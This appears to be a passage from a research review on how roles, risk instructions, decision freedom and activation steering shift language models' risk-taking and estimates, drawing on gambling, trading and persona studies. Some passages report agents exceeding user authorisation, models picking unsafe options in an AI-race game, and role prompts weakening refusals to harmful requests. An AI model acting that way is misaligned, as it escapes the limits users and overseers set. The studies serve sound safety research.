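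The description of the executive could also change when a model took risks. Without one, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when its company was leading and 33% when it was last. With the two most risk-tolerant descriptions, those rates rose to 63% and 50%. Testing only companies in the lead would therefore have shown a larger effect than testing only companies in last place.

### Are instructions more powerful than roles?

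These results suggest that a stated attitude to risk has a large and fairly predictable effect, and a job title has a weaker one. However, the studies measure risk differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Abdullahi and colleagues measured both effects on the same scale and found the opposite.

The study compared a plain emergency physician role with a bold one and a cautious one. In three of the five models, both the bold and cautious versions sent more patients to emergency care than the plain physician did, but by at most 4 per 100. A medical role by itself had added as many as 21 per 100. The models also differed in whether the bold or the cautious physician sent more patients. HuatuoGPT-72B sent 72% of patients to emergency care as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, while MedGemma-27B sent 85% as a cautious physician and 87% as a bold one.

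The role's effect on the balance of errors was no more predictable. Making the physician cautious raised HuatuoGPT-72B's risk sensitivity from 0.01 to 0.14, as expected, but in MedGemma-27B and one other model, risk sensitivity was higher for the bold physician.

A likely reason is that "bold" doesn't indicate which decision to make. A bold physician might send a patient home despite some doubt, or order emergency treatment before the diagnosis is clear. "Emergency physician" only names a role, but it is closely associated with one of the three possible answers. Whether the words describe a job or a temperament may therefore matter less than whether they favour one of the available options.

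This explanation fits most of the other results. "Over-order" means choosing a larger number, and "lean toward the bolder option" means choosing a location with a larger reward and greater danger. "CEO" doesn't indicate how much money to move, which may be why models with that title made such different choices. But the instruction to seek the highest average payoff also favoured particular locations, and the model still chose badly, so even a clear instruction can fail if the model misjudges which choice would satisfy it.

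The word "cautious" may affect advice more reliably than decisions. In a separate test, Abdullahi and colleagues used models to judge answers to patients' open-ended questions, and these models often rated the cautious physician's answers as safer than the bold physician's. The tasks were different, so this isn't a direct comparison.

The study also leaves unclear how much of the medical roles' effect came from their medical content. It compared those roles only with a helpful assistant and no role, and an unrelated description might also have changed some decisions. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* includes such a description, of a punctual user, as a control.

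For the company moving its database, telling the model "You are a bold engineer" would probably make it more likely to recommend moving everything tonight, because the other option is clearly the careful one. The effect of "You are a senior executive" is harder to predict, because an executive might want the move finished quickly or might worry more about an outage. If the company wanted the model to accept a greater chance of failure in return for a faster move, it would do better to tell the model that directly.

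### Differences between models with no role

Some models take far more risk than others even without an assigned role. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play poker, with six copies of the same model at each table. The most cautious models chose to bet in about 18% to 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 did so in about 45%. The differences between models were larger than the variation across a single model's 30 sessions.

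Pham and colleagues found an even wider range in the AI race. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 17% of the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 83%. People chose it in 56% of those rounds.

Combining results from such different models can be misleading. A bold role could raise GPT-5-nano's rate by 40 points, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by at most 17. If the actual increases were 40 and 5 points, the average of 22.5 would describe neither model. And if most runs with an executive role used a bold model and most runs without it used a cautious one, the role would seem to increase risk-taking in the combined results even if it had no effect.

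Subtracting each model's usual level of risk would not fully solve the problem, because models also respond differently to the same change. Rong and colleagues raised the larger of poker's two compulsory bets in steps from 10 chips to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. The share of hands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by almost 5 percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising the bet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. An experiment on roles run only at low stakes could therefore rank the models differently from one run at high stakes.

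All 400 agents in the foraging experiment were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, so the averages are precise for that model but may not apply to others. Testing more copies wouldn't show whether they do. With no instruction, the copies also behaved more alike than the human participants did, with a standard deviation of θ of 0.19 compared with 0.33.

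## Does real freedom to decide make a model take more risk?

Some older models take much more risk in gambling games when they control more of the decision. The main evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* by Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), who varied what six models could decide without giving them a title or rank. The researchers use "addiction-like" for patterns of play, such as raising bets after a loss, and do not claim that models crave anything.

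### A slot machine that loses money

Each model started with $100 and chose in every round whether to bet or stop. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. A $10 bet therefore returned 0.3 × $30 = $9 on average, a 10% loss, so the best strategy was to stop before the first bet.

Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and another 1,600 in which it chose a stake between $5 and $100. Lee and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the prompt by including or leaving out five short texts: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that there was a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning.

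| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | Rounds with $10 bets | Rounds with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose the stake, but the rules made some increase likely. When bets were fixed at $10, a model had to play at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the chance of losing ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Even a player who never stopped would last 100 rounds on average. A model that chose its stake could lose everything in one bet, and Gemini did so on its first bet in 320 of the 769 games where it went bankrupt.

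Llama lost money mostly because it continued to play. It kept betting its winnings, so its bets added up to an average of $570 per game. A 10% loss on that amount is $57, close to the $60 it actually lost.

Models also changed their bets in response to results. When they could choose how much to bet, the share of their balance that they staked rose by an average of 58% after a single loss. With fixed bets, it rose by 10% because the balance had shrunk. When models could choose, the share also rose by 28% after a win, so they weren't only chasing losses. But these averages count any decrease as zero, which exaggerates the typical change.

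### Setting a goal

The second game offered a safe exit and three gambles that all lost money on average. In the version for Llama and Gemma, the riskiest gamble had a 10% chance of paying nine times the stake, and the safest had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times. Both returned an average of 90 cents per dollar bet, so choosing the riskiest gamble showed a preference for risk rather than a hope of better average returns.

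Asking the models to set their own goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference in this game. With the goal prompt, the models also chose the riskiest gamble in 38–42% of decisions, up from 26–32%. The effect on bankruptcy ranged from an increase of 33 percentage points in GPT-4o mini to almost nothing in Gemma.

The goals often failed to work as stopping points. The model raised its stated target during play in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt. In other games, the model kept playing to reach a target it had fallen short of. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku had $66 left and still aimed for $100.

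In the slot-machine task, the goal prompt told the model to set a target amount and base its decisions on it. Lee and colleagues treat goal-setting as a kind of autonomy, but models without the prompt were equally free to choose a target. A model can reach a target above its current balance only by gambling, so the instruction may have increased risk-taking by giving the model a reason to play.

The difference between the goal prompt and the reward instruction doesn't appear in the slot machine either. When Llama and Gemma chose their own stakes, the goal prompt raised the share of the balance they bet by 5.0 percentage points, and the reward instruction raised it by 5.6.

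### Which freedom makes the difference?

Models that chose their stakes on the slot machine could also make larger bets. To separate the effect of choice from that of larger bets, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini the same maximum bet whether the stake was fixed or chosen. Fixed stakes were always the maximum, while models choosing their stakes could bet any amount up to it. The prompt included all five added texts.

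| Maximum bet | Bankrupt with fixed stake | Bankrupt with chosen stake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% | 7.3 points |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% | 37.3 points |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% | 22.0 points |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% | 45.3 points |

Larger possible bets therefore can't explain the whole effect. But the models often didn't bet when the fixed stake was high, which also widened the gap. GPT-4o mini bet in only 36% of games with a fixed $70 stake, and it couldn't go bankrupt in the rest.

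Gemini provides a better comparison because it bet in every game when the maximum bet was $70. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when the stake was fixed and 62% when it could choose, although its average bet was smaller when it could choose ($48 against $65). It also played about twice as many rounds when it could choose, so it staked more in total. When Lee and colleagues counted only bankruptcies that occurred before the total staked passed $200, the rates were 18% with a fixed stake and 34% with a chosen one. The exact size of this difference is uncertain because there were only 50 games under each rule.

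Another experiment gave Llama one additional freedom at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

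Llama's bankruptcy rate rose sharply only when it could change its stake between rounds. Raising the maximum to $100 had no further effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing a new stake after a loss causes the extra bankruptcies. In a separate comparison, letting Gemma change its stake every round raised its bankruptcy rate from 1% to 15%, a much smaller increase than Llama's.

Part of the jump may simply come from Llama being able to keep playing with a much smaller bet when it could change the stake. After losing a $70 bet, it had $30 left, and under the fixed rule the next bet would take all of it. However, the option of a smaller bet doesn't explain everything. In the main experiment, Llama usually bet again after its first loss even when every bet was fixed at $10. But it still stopped after 9 rounds on average, compared with 28.5 when it chose the stake.

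Llama went bankrupt most often under the two rules where its average bet was smallest. Freedom to decide made the whole game riskier because Llama kept playing, even though it put less money at risk with each bet. Measuring only its first decision would not have shown this.

Lee and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that affects how much Llama and Gemma bet. They identified it by comparing activity in rounds with unusually large and unusually small bets. Strengthening the pattern while the models chose a stake raised bets, and removing it cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance. In Gemma, the pattern had a stronger effect when the prompt asked for a goal. This is evidence that the pattern helps set the size of bets, but it doesn't show that permission to choose a stake activates the pattern.

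### How far does the result extend?

All six models are small or old by current standards, and some took little risk without encouragement. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini never went bankrupt in the equal-maximum experiment with none of the five added texts. With all five, they went bankrupt in 40% and 56% of games, respectively, when they could choose a stake up to $70. The effect of the same freedom therefore depended on the rest of the prompt for these two models.

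GPT-4o mini still went bankrupt in 25% of games where it chose its own stakes, even when the prompt stated both the payout and the chance of winning. An instruction to maximise expected value worked better, reducing the average gap in bankruptcy rates between fixed and chosen stakes from 22 percentage points to 8 across five models. Gemini's gap fell from 20 points to 2, and Llama's from 76 to 40.

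That instruction also told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of the games in which it could choose its stake, so failing to work out the best strategy was probably not its only problem.

Because stopping was best, the models could use their freedom only to lose money on average. The Kelly formula shows how different a favourable game would be. It gives the share of a player's money that produces the fastest long-run growth, where *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit per dollar staked on a winning bet:

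(*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

For the slot machine, *r* is 2 and *p* is 0.3, so the formula gives −0.05 and the player should bet nothing. If the chance of winning were 40%, the formula would give 0.10, or a $10 bet from a balance of $100. In that game, a model that could choose to bet $10 would be much safer than one that had to bet $70.

The formula also shows why choosing a stake is dangerous for an overconfident model. If the true chance is 30% but the model estimates 40%, it will stake 10% of its money on a losing bet. A small fixed stake would limit the loss.

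Newer models may make better use of such freedom. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models and found that reasoning models tended to choose rationally, whether the prompt described a choice as a gain or a loss. Conversational models were less rational and more sensitive to wording. Most models in the gambling study are conversational, so its results may overstate how much risk a current reasoning model would take in the same games.

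*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker et al., 2026) tested five newer models on a simulated season of English football betting. The models built their own forecasts and chose their own stakes, and each played the season five times. They had to bet on every matchday, but could bet pennies. In 6 of the 25 runs, the model lost all its money. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, although they lost 8% and 11% on average. In one run, GPT-5.4 cut its bets to pennies after concluding that it couldn't reliably beat the bookmakers.

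The losses came mainly from poor forecasting, and poor control of stakes often made them worse. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for limiting its bets but never used it, then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one match. The benchmark shows how some newer models handle the freedom to choose stakes, but not how they would behave without it, because it had no version with fixed stakes. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* has the same limitation, because its slot-machine experiment let GPT-4.1 choose the stake in every condition.

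Trading agents in live use also choose how much to risk. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,400 completed trades by agents that mostly used simulated money at real market prices. The agents could use leverage, which enlarges both gains and losses. With five times leverage, a price fall of about 20% wipes out the money behind a bet on a rise.

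The agents' median leverage was five in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although the share of trades that ended in a forced sale rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. Leverage did rise with the owner's risk tolerance setting, by about 0.4 for each step on a five-step scale. For 45% of trades, agents calculated how close the trade was to a forced sale, but those trades ended in one more often than the others (5.8% against 1.2%). These results are observational, so other differences between the agents may explain some of them.

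The nearest test outside gambling and trading involved company investments. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had o4-mini act as a financial executive and divide $20 million between two divisions, one of which had done badly after an earlier investment. The model gave that division $4.65 million when it had made the earlier decision itself and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. In the original human experiment, participants responsible for a failed first investment were the most likely to keep investing.

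However, o4-mini had the same control over the $20 million in both cases. Only the prompt for the responsible executive included a warning that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have made the model more careful. Barkett and colleagues came closer to varying authority when they had two agents discuss the investment. The agents kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of runs when they decided as equals, but in 46.2% when one made the final decision and the other only advised. Giving one agent sole authority seems to have reduced this error.

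Barkett and colleagues got a very different result with a longer description of an executive. They described a vice-president whose reputation and stock options depended on the failing division, and who was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's education. In this role, o4-mini gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The stock options alone were a reason to favour the division, so the result can't be attributed to the executive's rank.

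### What about telling a model that it has authority?

The gambling study's prompt let the model choose its stake from a range, but never told it that it was powerful or had authority. The results therefore concern the choices available to a model, and they don't show that a sentence about authority would have the same effect. If every bet were still $10, telling the model "You have full authority over your bets" would give it no new way to lose money, although it might make the model more willing to keep playing.

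A limit stated only in words is also weaker than the fixed stakes in this study, which the game enforced. An agent can break a stated limit, so it may have more freedom than the prompt suggests. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2% of tasks.

Authority can also mean needing fewer approvals, which the gambling study did not test. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures which approvals an agent system needs separately from what the system can do. In its study of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, adding a second model as a reviewer changed whose approval some actions needed but not which outcomes the system could produce.

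If the company in the database example lets an agent decide what to do after a failed attempt, that freedom is similar to choosing a new stake after a loss. The agent might keep trying when one that had to ask permission would stop. But trying again to move a database may be worthwhile, unlike another bet on the slot machine, which never is. The gambling study is a good reason to check what an agent does after a failure, but it doesn't show whether more authority would make that agent's decisions worse.

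## Why would a few words in a prompt change an estimate?

Adding "You are a senior executive" to a prompt changes only the text a model reads, whereas a limit on stakes changes what it can do. The added text could plausibly change an estimate for four reasons. The model might write what an executive would write (imitation), treat the wording as an order (instruction-following), answer a different question from the one the user meant (a changed task), or enter an internal state that also affects its other behaviour. Several of these could be true at once. The table shows what each predicts if the company in the database example adds "You are a bold executive" to its prompt.

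| Explanation | Prediction for the database move |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The estimate resembles those of executives in the training text, even if the prompt doesn't mention time or risk |
| Instruction-following | "Bold" changes the recommendation, "executive" changes little, and the model's assessment of the risks stays the same |
| Changed task | The effect disappears once the prompt specifies whose time to estimate and what counts as finished |
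| Internal state | Time estimates, confidence and risk-taking shift together, and altering the state directly has the same effect without the words |

The cause matters in practice. If the added words change how the model interprets the task, a developer could fix the problem by rewording the question, but a shift in the model's internal state could also affect behaviour that nobody is measuring.

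### Imitation

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, web pages and conversations. To do this well, it has to predict what many different characters would write, such as a nervous beginner or a confident manager. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. If so, a role label might move the model's replies towards a different character.

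Some odd behaviour fits this account. One Claude model that ran a vending-machine business promised to deliver a customer's purchases itself, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". It probably drew on text about human shopkeepers, since a developer would have no reason to train it to say this. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the link between human characters and the Assistant more directly. The researchers trained models only on third-person stories about people, and the characters' traits then appeared in the Assistant's replies. For example, if friendly characters talked about crows in certain situations, the Assistant could start doing the same. Stories about impatient executives might influence a model in the same way, but this experiment changed the model's training, not its prompt.

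Text in a prompt can change a model's answers even if it doesn't assign a role. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave a 2023 ChatGPT model questionnaires about its values after showing it unrelated text. Paragraphs about different kinds of music, such as jazz and heavy metal, led to significantly different scores on nine of ten personal values. Putting the questions in C++ code instead of a chat lowered the score for benevolence. The music paragraphs contained no instructions, so instruction-following can't explain their effect. However, the changes in scores were hard to predict, whereas imitating an executive should push estimates in a consistent direction.

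### Instruction-following

An instruction can change a model's answer without changing its judgement. A model told to be bold might recommend the overnight move while still giving it a 70% chance of success. If the word "bold" also affected its judgement, its estimate would probably rise above 70%.

An instruction can easily look like a change of personality, as Bose (2026) shows in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Bose ran classic psychology experiments on language models, sometimes adding a sentence that described the model as agreeable or disagreeable. The agreeable version "values group harmony highly", and the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". In an experiment on whether the model goes along with a group's wrong answer, these phrases come close to telling it whether to conform.

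Such a sentence can mask the effect the experiment is meant to measure. In another of Bose's experiments, a simulated colleague made a demanding request, in some cases after doing the model a favour. The agreeable model always complied and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour, so it was impossible to tell whether favours matter to a model with either personality.

However, the disagreeable sentence also had an effect that its wording doesn't explain. People tend to prefer a sure outcome when a choice concerns gains and a gamble when it concerns losses. When the prompt named the experiment that tests for this pattern, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B chose the sure outcome 62 percentage points more often for gains than for losses. With the disagreeable sentence, it chose the sure outcome 32 points less often for gains than for losses. The sentence doesn't mention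 gambling, but the model may have extended "disagreeing with others" to doing the opposite of the experiment's expected result.

### A changed task

An estimate can change a lot when the model reads the question differently. In AgentTime, asking about a skilled human instead of "you" made forecasts three or four times as long. A role could lead the model to misread "you" as a skilled human without anyone noticing.

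A role can also change whether a model will do the task. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of its own group and another group. When the prompt named the experiment and the groups were based on taste in paintings, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no personality description, 2.5% when told it was agreeable and 1.9% when told it was disagreeable. The opposite descriptions had almost the same effect, so the model can't simply have been following their wording. It may have treated the request as role-play once it had a character, but Bose did not test whether a neutral description, such as a name, would also reduce refusals.

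Models may also recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its published result. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people say which of three lines matches a fourth after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third go along with the group. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when Bose presented this as a routine task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment. In those replies, the model stated the correct answer and then chose the group's.

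The two Llama models in the study almost never conformed, with or without the label. But when the prompt both named the experiment and described Llama 3.3 70B as agreeable, it conformed 46.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% on an equivalent task that used invented symbols instead of lines. This suggests that the model was recalling the original experiment. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B conformed 85.8% of the time with the symbols, so recall can't explain most of its conformity.

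The name of an experiment can also act as an instruction, so recognition isn't the only possible explanation. A model told that it is in a "conformity experiment" might conform for that reason alone. Bose has not yet tested giving a model the wrong label, which would help separate the two explanations. Naming an experiment also doesn't always produce the expected result. The sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, was essentially absent in gpt-oss-120B under every condition.

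Weick and Guinote's work on power creates a similar problem. If a prompt asks a model to recall having power and then predict how long a formatting task will take, a short estimate might come from their published result being in the model's training data.

### Activation steering and the Assistant Axis

To test the internal-state explanation, researchers can change a model's internal state without changing the prompt. A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs, usually in four steps:

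1. Give the model two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of risk-seeking and risk-averse people, and record its activations.
2. Average the activations for each set and subtract the risk-averse average from the risk-seeking one. The difference is a direction.
3. Rescale the direction to a length of 1, then multiply it by the chosen strength.
4. Add the result to the activations while the model answers a question, subtract it in another run, and compare the answers.

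Real models use thousands of numbers at each layer, but suppose each list had only three, with averages of (4, 1, 2) for the risk-seeking texts and (1, 1, 6) for the risk-averse ones. The difference is (3, 0, −4), which has a length of 5, so the rescaled direction is (0.6, 0, −0.8). Adding it at a strength of 2 would change activations of (2, 3, 1) to (3.2, 3, −0.6).

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to measure how far a model had moved from its usual character. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts for each role. After discarding replies that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation as its usual self minus its average across the roles it fully adopted.

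When Lu and colleagues steered models along this axis, away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to adopt a new identity. Given the role of a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its name as Qwen, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that relied on assigning them a role.

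The researchers could also stop a model from drifting too far. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

new activations = *h* − *v* × min(*p* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the axis rescaled to a length of 1, *p* is the model's position on the axis and *τ* is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up by 2 and leaves a model at 6 unchanged. In the two models where it was tested, capping cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability.

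These results show that a role can come with an internal change that affects other behaviour. But a model's position on the axis doesn't determine all its behaviour. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet models playing the demon gave more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues measured identity, harmful replies and general ability, not time estimates or confidence.

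An executive role might not move a model far along the axis. The consultant, analyst and evaluator roles were all near the Assistant end, and models usually accepted professional roles while still identifying as AI. If a role did make a model present itself as a person, such as Alex Carter, the model might also start to estimate how long a person would take to do the work. The internal change would then have changed what the model was estimating.

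### Self-described and actual risk-taking

If a bold role puts a model into a general risk-seeking state, the model should both describe itself as bolder and take more risk. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tested this with activation steering in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that some would end the round with a large penalty. In the other, it chose how many times to pump a balloon that could burst. Two questionnaires measured how the model described itself.

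The researchers built directions from several sources, including the model's own choices. To build a direction from those choices, they compared the model's activations on card games where it tended to turn over many cards with its activations on games where it turned over few. The table counts the combinations of method, model and test in which steering had the intended effect and clearly outperformed random directions.

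| Source of the direction | Changed risk-taking | Changed self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person's character | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Little effect overall |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Self-described and actual risk-taking usually did not change together. Only task instructions regularly changed both, and much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues, such as a tendency to choose larger numbers. After the researchers removed those cues from the directions, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. The directions based on the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched between the card and balloon tasks.

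By combining two directions, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk, or the opposite. This worked in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model that describes itself as bold may therefore be no more willing to take risks.

The same pattern appeared, less sharply, when the researchers put the texts in system prompts. Task instructions typically affected choices and self-descriptions about equally, while descriptions of character affected self-descriptions nearly six times as much as choices. Prompts had much larger effects than steering at its standard strength, so a description of character can change behaviour somewhat. Such descriptions changed choices substantially in the foraging experiment, which used a different model, different wording and a task with feedback.

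### Beliefs from prompts and beliefs from training

A prompt might also change a model less deeply than training does. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions that reflected one belief about itself, such as being incapable or capable. "Belief" here means a consistent pattern of responses, not an inner experience.

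The training affected tasks it hadn't covered. The "incapable" version picked "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one, even on factual questions both could get right. That phrase appeared in only 4 of the incapable version's 343 training replies, so it wasn't simply repeating its training text.

Wu and colleagues then put the beliefs in prompts instead and tested four tasks in four models. In 14 of the 16 combinations of task and model, at least one prompt reproduced the effect of training. For two of the tasks, the table shows the difference in percentage points between the incapable and capable versions, using the most effective of three prompts.

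| Model | "I don't know", trained | "I don't know", prompted | Giving up on hard problems, trained | Giving up on hard problems, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.9 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 27.2 |

Prompting had a much larger effect on giving up than training did, so it was not just a weaker form of training. One possible reason is that a model told it is incapable can take this as an instruction to fail.

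Prompted and trained beliefs also differed in a questionnaire where models chose between six replies to an everyday situation. Models with a prompted belief favoured replies that expressed it, but this preference almost disappeared after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how closely each reply resembled the training text. The trained models' preference remained. Prompted beliefs may therefore depend more on matching similar text, although the analysis was exploratory and the prompts still changed behaviour on other tasks.

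The effect of training on confidence was less specific and seems to depend on how positive the belief is, not just on whether it concerns ability. On a scale from 1 to 9, models trained to believe they were incapable rated their confidence 0.7 to 2.3 points lower than those trained to believe they were capable. The difference was 1.4 to 2.5 points when the beliefs were about being worthless or worthy, and 0.9 to 1.4 points when they were about being unlovable or lovable. In Llama and Gemma, factual accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

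Wu and colleagues did not measure stated confidence when they put the beliefs in a prompt, so it isn't clear that a prompt would have the same effect. If it did, "You are a powerful executive" might raise confidence only because it is flattering. Comparing it with an equally positive sentence about something else, such as "Everyone enjoys your company", would help show whether power matters.

### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

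Instruction-following is the simplest explanation for the effect of a word like "bold" when one option is obviously the bold one. But it can't be the only reason wording changes models' answers, because unrelated paragraphs changed them too, and opposite personality descriptions reduced refusals by similar amounts.

The evidence also counts against a single risk-seeking state, at least in the small models tested with steering. If there were one, the same steering direction should have changed both self-descriptions and choices, and worked in both games. Wu and colleagues found directions that reproduced 30% to 60% of the effect of training, but they tested them only on the questionnaire, so separate influences could still shape what a model reports and what it does.

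Rewording the prompt provides another test, because a stable internal state should persist when the wording changes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 personal attributes, such as risk tolerance, changed models' choices between two answers. In all six models, effects estimated from earlier wordings predicted responses to a reworded prompt less well than effects estimated from the new wording. Changing only the examples in the prompt often worsened the predictions less. An effect of "You are a senior executive" might therefore be smaller or absent with "You hold a senior executive position".

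When a prompt only assigns a role, imitation is harder to distinguish from an internal state, because a model imitating an executive must also represent the role internally. These two explanations differ in whether that representation also affects other behaviour. The possibility that the label changed the task is easier to rule out. If "You are a senior executive" still shortened a forecast when the prompt specified whose time to estimate and what counted as finished, imitation or an internal state would be more likely. No published experiment seems to have measured time estimates while steering a model's activations.

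## Does the effect matter when models work as agents?

A role that changes an agent's estimate matters only if the agent then does something different. Agents can use estimates to decide whether to start a task, how much time to ask for, when to give up and when to consult a person. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a role changes an estimate and, as a result, one of these decisions, but several studies have tested parts of that process. A small shift in an estimate often doesn't change what the agent does, but it can have serious consequences if the agent was already close to acting or makes the same decision many times.

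### Whether to start a task or consult a person

Suppose an agent gains 1 point if a task succeeds, loses 3 if it fails and gets nothing if it declines. If *p* is the chance of success, trying the task earns an average of

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Suppose the true chance is 60% but the agent estimates 70%. It is overconfident but still declines the task, so the error doesn't affect its score. If an executive role raises the estimate to 80%, the agent tries the task and loses 0.6 points on average. The table applies the same 10-percentage-point increase to four invented cases.

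| True chance | Estimate without role | Estimate with role | Decision | Average effect of the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 80% | Declines, then tries | Loses 0.6 |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | Declines, then tries | Gains 0.2 |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | Declines both times | None |
| 90% | 85% | 95% | Tries both times | None |

In the second case the agent was underconfident, so the role improved its decision. In the last two, the estimate was too far from 75% for the role to change the decision.

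The choice between acting alone and consulting a person has the same structure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is above

1 − (cost of consulting / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as consulting, the threshold is again 75%. They also show that an agent that overestimates its chances of success by a fixed amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. Adding 10 points to every estimate has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 75% to 65%, so a developer who sees only the agent's actions can't tell whether a role has made it more confident or more willing to take risks.

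The harm from a shift also depends on how overconfident the agent already is. Suppose the agent in the first example is offered many tasks, with true chances of success spread evenly from 50% to 100%. If its estimates are accurate, it takes only the tasks above 75%. A role that raises its estimates by 10 percentage points makes it also take those between 65% and 75%. These are a fifth of all tasks and lose 0.2 points each on average, so the role lowers its score by 0.04 points per task offered. If the agent already overestimates by 10 percentage points, it loses those 0.04 points without the role. Adding the role makes it take tasks with a true chance as low as 55%, which raises the loss to 0.16 points per task offered. The role then adds a loss of 0.12 points, three times as much as for the accurate agent. Most tested models are already overconfident about success, so a further increase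 would do more harm than it would if their estimates were accurate.

Models act at very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then choose whether to act on the prediction or hand the decision to a person. Each prompt gave a hint and its accuracy. From the models' choices, the researchers estimated the hint accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its decisions. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to hand decisions over no matter how accurate the hint was. If a role raised a model's confidence from 70% to 80%, GPT-5-mini would probably still act and Llama would probably still consult a person.

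The prompts behind those figures didn't mention costs. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added that a wrong answer cost four times as much as consulting, GPT-5-mini made the better choice 76% of the time, up from 65%. Adding more reasoning raised this to 87%. Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially, from 62% to 79%, only when it was both told the costs and allowed to reason.

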